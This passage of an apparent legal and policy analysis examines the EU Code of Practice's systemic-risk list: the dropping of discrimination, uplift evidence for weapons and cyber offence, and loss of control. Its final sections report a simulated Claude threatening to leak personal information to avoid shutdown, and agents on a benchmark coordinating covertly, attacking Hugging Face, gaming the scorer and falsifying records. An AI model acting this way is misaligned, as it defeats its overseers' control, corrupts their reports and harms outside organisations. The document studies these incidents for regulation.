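Five of the 13 categories overlap with the final four risks. Warfare includes CBRN weapons, control corresponds to loss of control, security includes cyber warfare, and harmful manipulation falls partly under information and partly under democracy. Another six appear in the Code only among the examples for screening: discrimination, fundamental rights, the economy, the environment, harms to non-humans, and concentration of power. The last two, governance (regulators failing to keep up with AI) and irreversible change to society, have no direct counterpart among the Code's risks, although the Code does treat irreversibility as a contributing characteristic.

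The 50 sources are even more varied. A developer could test for some of them, such as limited resistance to adversarial attacks or the ability to make pathogens more dangerous. Others, including competition between countries, advertising-driven business models and winner-take-all markets, are largely beyond one company's control. The Code's own list of sources focuses much more on the model and how people use it.

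The taxonomy can't show that the drafters ignored most of the literature. Uuk and colleagues record what academics discuss without judging how plausible or important each risk is, and they list the categories alphabetically. A risk that one paper mentions in passing could get the same kind of entry as one that dozens of papers analyse. Uuk and colleagues quote the Act's definition, but in practice they treat any large-scale risk to society as systemic, and they include literature on AI in general. They don't ask whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition the drafters relied on in March.

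Their finding that systemic risks are usually gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident, does count against the final list. The drafters' criteria favour harms that happen quickly and that a few people can cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Biased hiring fits both criteria poorly because it can build up over years through thousands of employers, even if the total damage is enormous.

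The drafters could also consult *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey that asked experts which safeguards would work. Across four areas of risk, 62% to 87% of them agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. This supports the Code's requirement for outside evaluators, but it doesn't help much in deciding which risks those evaluators should assess.

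### The drafters' reasons

In the summary of changes to the third draft, the drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had considered, though they still called those risks serious. These rules were the Act's own chapters on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers.

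The point about capabilities is the better of the two. The Code can't change Article 3(65), and the evidence on whether frontier models discriminate more than older ones is mixed. But the drafters could have kept the risk despite the mixed evidence, especially as they had written the precautionary principle into the previous draft.

The argument from other laws is weaker because the drafters didn't apply it consistently. They kept manipulation on the list although the Act separately bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the third draft even used the Commission's guidelines on that ban to explain what harmful manipulation means. The argument has also become weaker since March 2025, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules, the obvious place to deal with biased hiring software, to December 2027. Equality and data protection law apply in the meantime, but neither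 requires developers of general-purpose models to test them for bias before release in the way the Code would have.

The final Code adds that the choice of the four risks takes into account "international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110" (Appendix 1.4, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute). Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to consider such approaches when it encourages codes of practice, and recital 110 summarises the risks they have identified so far. That summary includes CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. Manipulation matches less closely, since the recital refers to disinformation.

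However, the same summary includes harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to "individuals, communities or societies". International approaches can therefore explain why most of the four risks are on the list, but not why discrimination is missing from it.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups were unhappy even when discrimination was a mandatory risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, complained in its submission on the first draft that the taxonomy favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights that were already supported by evidence (CDT, 2024). The word "theoretical" looks dated after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, but those break-ins don't weaken the evidence on discrimination or justify leaving discrimination out.

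The objections became much sharper in March. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy, yet none was on the mandatory list. A joint letter from civil society groups, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protested that the drafters had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures. Discrimination had indeed gone from mandatory to voluntary. The two kinds of images had never been mandatory, but the December draft would have committed signatories to considering them, and the March draft made even that optional.

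The hardest protest to ignore came from the Act's own negotiators. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. Brando Benifei had been one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The other six signatories came from four political groups, from the centre right to the Greens. The signatories wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary", and that this was never the intention of the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the EU institutions settle a law's final text.

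Their main legal argument is that the drafters used a test for classifying models to discard risks. On their reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine only whether it is covered. Once it is, the provider must assess any systemic risk it may pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and there is no need to narrow these risks further by severity or significance.

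This would make the law simpler and closer to the Digital Services Act, which Benifei and colleagues use as an analogy. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which defines a *risk*, not a model, and first requires that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. They quote the five protected interests from that definition without this condition. They also recall what the negotiators wanted, but the EU's Court of Justice gives little weight to an intention that the law's text doesn't express.

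The negotiators also cite the Court's rule that only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. That rule limits binding measures that other institutions adopt under a law. The Code is voluntary and can't amend the Act, so it is doubtful that the rule applies. Article 56, which the same negotiators agreed, also provides for codes of practice to identify types of systemic risk. Still, they had a point about the practical effect. If signatories don't assess discrimination and the Commission accepts their reasons, the unchanged text of Article 55 makes little difference to the people affected.

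Some of the dangers in their letter were still on the mandatory list. Large-scale election manipulation, for example, would largely fall under harmful manipulation. Discrimination and the spread of illegal content were more clearly missing. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* singled out the removal of discrimination, and took the drafters to be arguing that human rights risks are not among the main risks that stem from high-impact capabilities.

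### The case against a longer list

Companies have practical reasons to resist more mandatory risks. Each added risk requires another full assessment of every covered model, including models that seem unlikely to pose it. The drafters recognised in the second draft that many assessment methods come with "significant workload and costs". A model's developer also sees little of what happens inside a customer's hiring software, where much of any discrimination would occur.

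Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, raised a related problem but didn't conclude that the drafters should concentrate on extreme dangers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which commented on the first draft, predicted that work on some of the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. The company also feared that providers would handle those risks badly by looking only at the model and not its context. In its second *EU AI Act* post (2025), written after the third draft, it objected that the drafters had kept some of the most problematic categories while reducing transparency requirements, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations.

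Hugging Face and CDT both wanted more attention to risks that were already causing harm. Hugging Face doubted that testing a model on its own would do much about them. That is a serious doubt about discrimination, since bias can depend on the details of the task, but it also applies to some of the mandatory risks. For example, the damage a model can do in a cyberattack depends partly on the tools it has and the defences it meets.

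### The July compromise

The final Code partly met the critics' demands by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they screen. In two smaller changes, the drafters added infringement of fundamental rights to the list of capabilities that can be sources of risk and gave disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. The new capability seems meant to answer the objection based on Article 3(65).

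At the same time, the drafters made it easier to justify leaving a risk out. The third draft listed six considerations for choosing additional risks, one of which was whether the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The final version makes this an essential characteristic. A company can choose to assess discrimination under either text, but it now has firmer grounds for refusing.

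The compromise is a defensible interpretation of the Act, but it leaves the factual question about discrimination open. The drafters could have asked signatories to run the same realistic bias tests on each new model and its predecessor, without first deciding that discrimination was systemic. These tests would have taken much less work than a full assessment and produced the evidence needed to apply Article 3(65).

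In their July statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not say whether the treatment of discrimination was one of them.

### Who should decide

Parliament and the Council left the list to the Code. Thirteen experts chose its four mandatory risks, and signatories decide which other risks to add. Carey sees this delegation as one of the main consequences of the Act's vague concept of systemic risk, and contrasts two views of risk that help explain the dispute. In the realist view, risks are facts about the world that experts can identify and manage as a technical exercise. In the sociological view, what counts as a risk also depends on a society's values and on who has the power to decide.

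The history of the list somewhat supports the sociological view. The drafters removed discrimination after changing their emphasis, without citing any new finding about it. Better measurements might establish how often a model discriminates or how much it helps someone make a pathogen, but not how many unfair job rejections are as bad as a small chance of an epidemic. Anyone who allocates a limited testing budget has to make some judgement of that kind.

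Palumbo calls systemic risk management a form of quasi-regulation, in which companies have to balance conflicting constitutional interests. Other EU laws already require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. Palumbo considers it unprecedented that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act also require them to protect values such as public security and civic discourse, which are politically contested and which the law leaves largely undefined.

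If the worry is that companies will make political choices, discrimination would have been a safer risk to make mandatory than harmful manipulation. EU law defines illegal discrimination, and courts have applied those definitions for decades, yet signatories can screen that risk out. They must assess harmful manipulation, which requires them to decide when persuasion becomes a distortion of people's beliefs.

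The best reply to Carey and Palumbo is that neither the experts nor the companies make the final decision. The Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate, and the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. If the Commission concluded that a model posed a systemic risk of discrimination, it could enforce Article 55 against a signatory that had screened the risk out. The drafters stated in the preamble to the third draft that gaps in the Code do not relieve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The drafting was also fairly open, unlike the trilogue that produced the Act's definition, which took place in private. The experts received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and they published reasons for many of their changes.

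This is legally correct, but the Commission's check is less independent than it sounds. Its AI Office selected the drafters and gave them legal advice, so the Commission was judging work its own staff had supported. Parliament had no vote on the Code. Benifei and colleagues could only ask Virkkunen to reject any version that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy. The Commission endorsed the final version three weeks after it was published.

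In a note in the second draft, the AI Office observed that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the voluntary Code, and suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code. Moving it to the guidelines would have made the Commission, which answers to Parliament, directly responsible for including or omitting discrimination.

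Companies will also have a say in any future list, because under the third draft an update would apply only to signatories that sign it. If a revised Code made discrimination a fifth mandatory risk, a company could decline to sign it and show compliance with Article 55 in some other way. To make that company assess discrimination anyway, the Commission would have to establish that Article 55 itself requires the assessment, and defend that reading in court if a provider challenged it.

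## Assessing weapons risks and cyber offence

In two of the four mandatory risks, CBRN weapons and cyber offence, a person does the harm with the model's help. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines both as risks from "enabling" attacks and names two ways a model could do this, by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers matter for people who couldn't mount an attack without the model, while greater impact matters for those who already could, such as a state laboratory or an experienced criminal gang.

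### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

"Enabling" sets a low threshold. A model enables an attack if it solves one problem the attacker is stuck on, even if most of the plan comes from elsewhere.

The definition covers "attacks or accidents", and an accident can happen without a malicious actor. A well-meaning graduate student could follow a model's advice, grow a virus without adequate containment and infect a neighbourhood. The clause on barriers mentions only malicious actors, but it begins "This includes", so it illustrates the risk without limiting it. The usual tests count how many people finish a task, so they reveal little about accidents, which can happen halfway through. A model that helps more beginners get halfway could cause more accidents even if none of them finishes.

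The Code lists six stages at which a model could help: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. As worded, the definition is met if a model helps with any one of them. But whether that help makes an attack easier depends on which stage the attacker can't complete, since someone who can't produce a pathogen gains nothing from a better plan for spreading it. The definition also covers "related weapons or materials", so a stolen radioactive source counts even if nobody has built it into a weapon.

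The definition sets no minimum scale, so it covers a gas attack that kills two people as well as an epidemic. It also covers four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while most public testing covers two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its model for vetted users, reports tests on chemical and biological weapons but has no section on radiological or nuclear ones. A signatory must assess all four, regardless of what it publishes.

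### Cyber offence

The cyber definition is narrower at the start. It covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and the Code doesn't define either adjective. Read literally, the phrase requires an attack to be both, which would exclude ten million crude phishing emails (not sophisticated) and a theft from one bank through an unknown software flaw (not large-scale). The rest of the definition is looser, referring to offensive cyber operations in general and giving four examples of how a model could help: finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, operational use, and scaling up attacks. A model could therefore matter by making the phishing more sophisticated or by helping the bank thief attack on a large scale.

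"Sophisticated" has to describe the attack, not the attacker. Otherwise, an attack in which a teenager shut down a power company with a single request to a model would count as unsophisticated, and the definition would stop covering the risk as models improved.

The Code's definition of cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure but is not limited to them. It does not mention accidents, so the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers during tests fit better under loss of control.

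Defenders also look for flaws in software. Anthropic lets every user of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, search source code for vulnerabilities, while its filters block other cyber requests that could be risky. Anthropic is making a reasonable bet that defenders will gain more from these searches than attackers will. But the Code lists automated vulnerability discovery as a way of enabling attacks, so a signatory making this bet should be able to support it with evidence.

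### Lower than what, for whom and by how much

"Significantly lowering the barriers" is a comparison, and the Code leaves out most of its terms.

One missing term is the baseline for measuring uplift, the improvement that a model brings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out how companies define uplift. Amazon counts help beyond publicly available research or tools, while Meta's baseline is textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The choice of baseline matters more every year. If beginners succeed at a task 5% of the time with the internet, 15% with last year's model and 20% with the new one, the new model quadruples their success rate compared with the internet but raises it by only a third compared with last year's model.

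The Act's definition of systemic risk is best read as calling for a comparison with a less advanced model. Most uplift studies instead use a control group with internet access and no AI. That is the right comparison for judging how dangerous a model is, but it can't show whether the danger is specific to the most advanced models. To show both, a signatory needs three groups: one with internet access only, one with an older model and one with the new model.

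The Code also doesn't specify who the malicious actors are. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it considers well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist. A model can help one of these groups much more than the other. People with science degrees far outnumber weapons teams, but the teams are already much closer to succeeding.

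*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a threshold of "material uplift" for not explaining what counts as material. The Code also leaves "significantly" undefined. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% triples it, while a rise from 40% to 60% increases it by only half. Among 1,000 attempts, however, the first rise adds 20 successes and the second adds 200. The Code's term also differs from statistical significance, which only means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. A trivial effect can be statistically significant in a large study, and a small study can miss a dangerous one.

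### From a success rate to the chance of an attack

Even a precise measure of uplift doesn't show how likely an attack is. In an invented example, four people without expert training seriously try to make a weapon each year. With only the internet, 5% of them manage to produce it. Of those who do, 2% also complete every other step, including avoiding the police and releasing the weapon effectively. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 4 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

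| Case | Attempts a year | Produce the weapon | Complete the other steps | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 5% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Model helps with production | 4 | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Safeguards keep half the attackers from using it | 4 | 12.5% on average | 2% | 1.0% |
| Model also helps with other steps and attracts more attempts | 8 | 20% | 3% | 4.8% |

In each of the last three cases, an uplift study would find that production succeeds 20% of the time with the model and 5% without it, yet the chance of an attack varies from 1.0% to 4.8%. The study measures only how often production succeeds, so somebody has to estimate the other columns from police records, intelligence and guesswork.

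A model can also increase risk by making an attack more severe. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, raising its annual probability from 0.4% to 1.6% raises the expected deaths from 40 a year to 160. A model that left the probability at 0.4% but helped experts make a weapon four times as deadly would have the same effect, but a test of beginners would not detect it.

### The trial with 153 novices

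The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, where they worked on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

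Hong and colleagues made the test fairly favourable to AI. After four hours of training, participants could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

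Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its members got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

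The null result is rather uninformative about the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but few participants succeeded, so a handful of people could have changed the conclusion. Four more successes in the AI group would have doubled its rate to 10.4%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

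In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with models of the same generation. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy.

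These studies differ mostly in whether they test knowledge or practical skill. Participants in the laboratory trial had to keep cells sterile and recognise unhealthy ones. They also had trouble getting correct answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. A score on a biology test therefore overstates what a beginner can do in a laboratory, at least for now.

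Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against being reassured by this. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by practice, as a barrier, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The example supports them in one respect, since attackers select themselves and a very determined one may achieve what the average paid volunteer can't. But building a bomb is different from making a virus, and because he succeeded without AI, his case is little guide to how much AI adds.

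### What the trial says about later models

The trial provides little direct evidence about later models. The strongest general models during most of the trial were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the researchers who ran it wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that cited the trial in 2026 as evidence that its new model was safe would be relying on a test of different models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

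The control group's result is still useful for later trials. Experts had disagreed widely about how often beginners would succeed without AI, and the trial measured a rate of 6.6%. If the AI group finished 15 percentage points ahead in a repeat of the trial, it would be much clearer that something had changed. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. A frontier company could afford that, but would find it hard to fit such a trial into the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

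The trial also helps in estimating risk from uplift. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

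The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift little more than doubled the median outbreak forecast, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One possible explanation is that novices account for a third of the 0.3%. If their contribution rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the remaining 0.2% stays the same, the total is 0.7%. The forecasters did not necessarily reason this way, and their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents.

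### Newer models and more experienced users

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect on planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested this capability in a laboratory. Writing a workable protocol is a real barrier, but most of the novices in Hong's trial failed at a later stage.

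Question-and-answer tests are now of limited use for assessing weapons risks, because a test that every new model passes can't show how much one model adds over another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 says that a model first beat biology PhD holders on its question set in 2024, and that models have since moved far ahead of them.

Anthropic has published some of the most recent evidence, from tests of people with more training. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. This is one of the few results that compare a frontier model with an earlier one, as Article 3(65) seems to require.

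In an exercise Anthropic reported in June, seven chemists with PhDs planned a chemical attack using its Mythos 5 model, and three planned one using only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, though its plans still faced practical obstacles that the model couldn't remove. In a separate exercise, biologists worked in pairs with AI experts to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs took 16 hours.

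Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. With five or six teams, one unusually good biologist can reverse the ranking, so the result doesn't show that the newer model helps less. In the expert weapons tests, two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero out of four. The Code mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as ways for signatories to show that a test is rigorous, and these tests are weak on both.

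Even so, the results fairly consistently show that current models save trained people a great deal of time and can replace some specialist knowledge in planning. The models still present guesses as facts, and people with less expertise are less likely to notice. Nobody has published a trial on the scale of Hong's with 2026 models, or a large laboratory trial with experienced biologists. The second would probably be more informative about the danger.

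### Measured cyber capability

Cyber offence is easier to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. Evaluators can build a practice network and test whether a model can break into it. In AISI's tests, models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 a model also completed a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete on their own, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

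By April 2026, cyber capabilities had advanced much further. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the attack. The network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small or badly protected organisations, of which there are many.

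In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview and far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. It judged that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help even well-resourced attackers. In September, the company found Mythos 5.1 at least as good. It offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, partly because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could also do harm, as Anthropic acknowledges on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

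These tests measure what a model can do with an evaluator's setup. They aren't strictly uplift studies, because they don't measure how much the model improves a particular criminal's abilities. This difference matters less here than in biology, because a person who can instruct a capable agent doesn't need the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

### Misuse so far

Cyberattacks are also common enough that there are real cases to examine. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The company thought one person had done work that would once have needed a team. This is close to the Code's idea of a lower barrier, though it is debatable whether 17 victims make an attack "large-scale".

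In November 2025, Anthropic described a more serious case. A group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. By the company's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign. The attackers already had skill and money, and the model let them pursue more targets with the same staff, so the case belongs under greater impact. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

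Both cases involved models from 2025, well before the results with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported both cases itself, and a company sees only what happens on its own service, so no company's report would cover an attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately.

There is less evidence on weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, reported that it covers spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and unnamed users whose research could have led to biological weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic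 sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* overstates the findings by saying that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons. The report is evidence that people try, so it is relevant to the number of attempts in the invented example above, but it doesn't show that anyone succeeded or how much the model helped them.

### Do the two risks fit the Act's definition?

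Weapons risks and cyber offence both fit the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and they fit it better than discrimination or false statements do. Cyber offence is the clearest case, because frontier models complete attacks that earlier ones couldn't, and the improvement comes from greater skill rather than more users. For weapons, the comparison of 4.3 critical mistakes with 6.6 supports the same conclusion about planning, but the evidence doesn't yet support it for beginners in the laboratory. If a provider could screen this risk like the optional ones, it might cite Hong and colleagues to argue that even frontier models make no proven difference. The mandatory list prevents this, which is sensible when the alternative is to wait for a better trial or an attack.

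Neither definition mentions a market, so the effect on the Union market has to be inferred from the harm. This is straightforward for cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, paralysed the Danish shipping company Maersk and caused worldwide damage that the US government estimated at $10 billion. It also passed from a software supplier to its customers, which is a value chain in the ordinary sense. A model that helped someone repeat such an attack would easily meet the market requirement.

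A large epidemic would also have a significant impact on the Union market, since Covid-19 cut the EU's economic output by more than 5% in 2020. This is harder to show for small chemical attacks. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but it did no comparable damage to Japan's economy. A similar attack in Brussels would clearly be a chemical attack under the Code, but a lawyer could argue that its impact on the Union market was not significant. The Code's definition of cyber risk mostly avoids this problem by requiring attacks to be large-scale, while its definition of weapons risk has no such limit. Signatories have to assess the risk of smaller attacks anyway, because they accepted the Code's list of systemic risks. A provider that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to, at least for a model that helped with small chemical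 attacks and nothing worse.

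## Assessing loss of control

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike most weapons attacks and cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines it as the risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists several possible sources. A model might deceive people, seek power, resist changes to its goals or be misaligned with what people want or value. It might also reason about itself, copy or improve itself, or build or improve other AI without human help.

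### A condition without an injury

The definition describes a relationship between people and a model, so it can be met even when nobody has been harmed. For example, if a model copies itself to a rented server and its developer can't delete the copy, people have lost control of it even if the copy then does nothing.

It is also unclear whether people lose control of a model when they lose any one of the abilities to direct it, modify it or shut it down, or only when they lose all three. The wording can suggest all three, since someone who has "lost the ability to walk or talk" can usually do neither. But this strict reading would leave out a model that follows every instruction except the one to stop, which the drafters almost certainly did not want. Signatories must interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, and that favours the looser reading, under which losing one ability is enough.

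How broadly this definition applies depends on the word "reliably". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave staff steep discounts on request, and offered to deliver goods in person. Its operators could not reliably direct it to make a profit, though they could have switched it off. If this counts as loss of control, so does nearly every fault in an agent. The Code lists poor reliability as a separate source of risk, so the definition presumably covers only models that overstep the limits people set, not those that do their job badly within them. The paper also describes an experiment that comes closer to this narrower meaning. In a simulated company, Claude found emails about a plan to shut it down and threatened to reveal personal information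 unless the managers cancelled the plan.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reserves the term "loss of control" for much rarer scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It judged in February that current systems were not capable enough to bring about such scenarios. If a model escaped its developer's control for three days and was then cut off, the incident could meet the Code's definition but not the report's.

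The choice of definition affects the probability a signatory estimates. No case has ever met the report's definition, so any estimate based on it has to rest on argument. An estimate based on the Code's definition can draw on at least some recorded events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Many of these probably don't meet the Code's definition either, but they give a signatory a starting point for an estimate.

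### Where the harm comes in

The Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk require a signatory to connect loss of control to a harm and to an impact on the Union market.

The signatory could count the loss of control as a harm in itself, since recital 5 of the Act mentions societal harm. Arguably, a society is worse off once it can't correct or stop a powerful machine, even if the machine behaves well, just as a country is worse off if it can't vote out its government, even if that government rules well. On this view, the idle copy on the rented server already harms society as a whole. But nobody has a scale for the severity of that harm, and an idle copy affects no market. The market impact is easier to see if the model runs inside thousands of products, because firms might have to stop using it once its developer could no longer correct it.

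The alternative is to treat loss of control as a route to more familiar harms, such as stolen data or a power cut. This fits the wording better, because the Code refers to risks *from* losing the ability to control a model, and the market impact follows from the damage. But the signatory must then estimate both how likely people are to lose control and what the model would do next.

In a hypothetical example, people have a 1% chance each year of losing control of a model. If they do, the model has a 5% chance of causing €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × 0.05 × €10 billion, or €5 million a year. If a signatory also values the loss of control itself at €1 billion, that adds 0.01 × €1 billion, or €10 million a year, and triples the total. The Code doesn't settle whether signatories should include this second amount.

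Treating loss of control only as a route to other harms is enough for a lapse that ends within days. It works less well for a permanent loss, because people couldn't correct whatever the model did afterwards, and no set of scenarios covers an open-ended future. There is then a good argument for also counting the loss itself as a harm, especially as the Code treats irreversibility as a mark of systemic risk.

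### The break-ins disclosed in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at the company investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

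Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass anyway. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least a fifth showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. As far as the investigators could see, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the people supervising them.

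The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse, or those agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

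In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four smaller incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Each model worked alone and kept to its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

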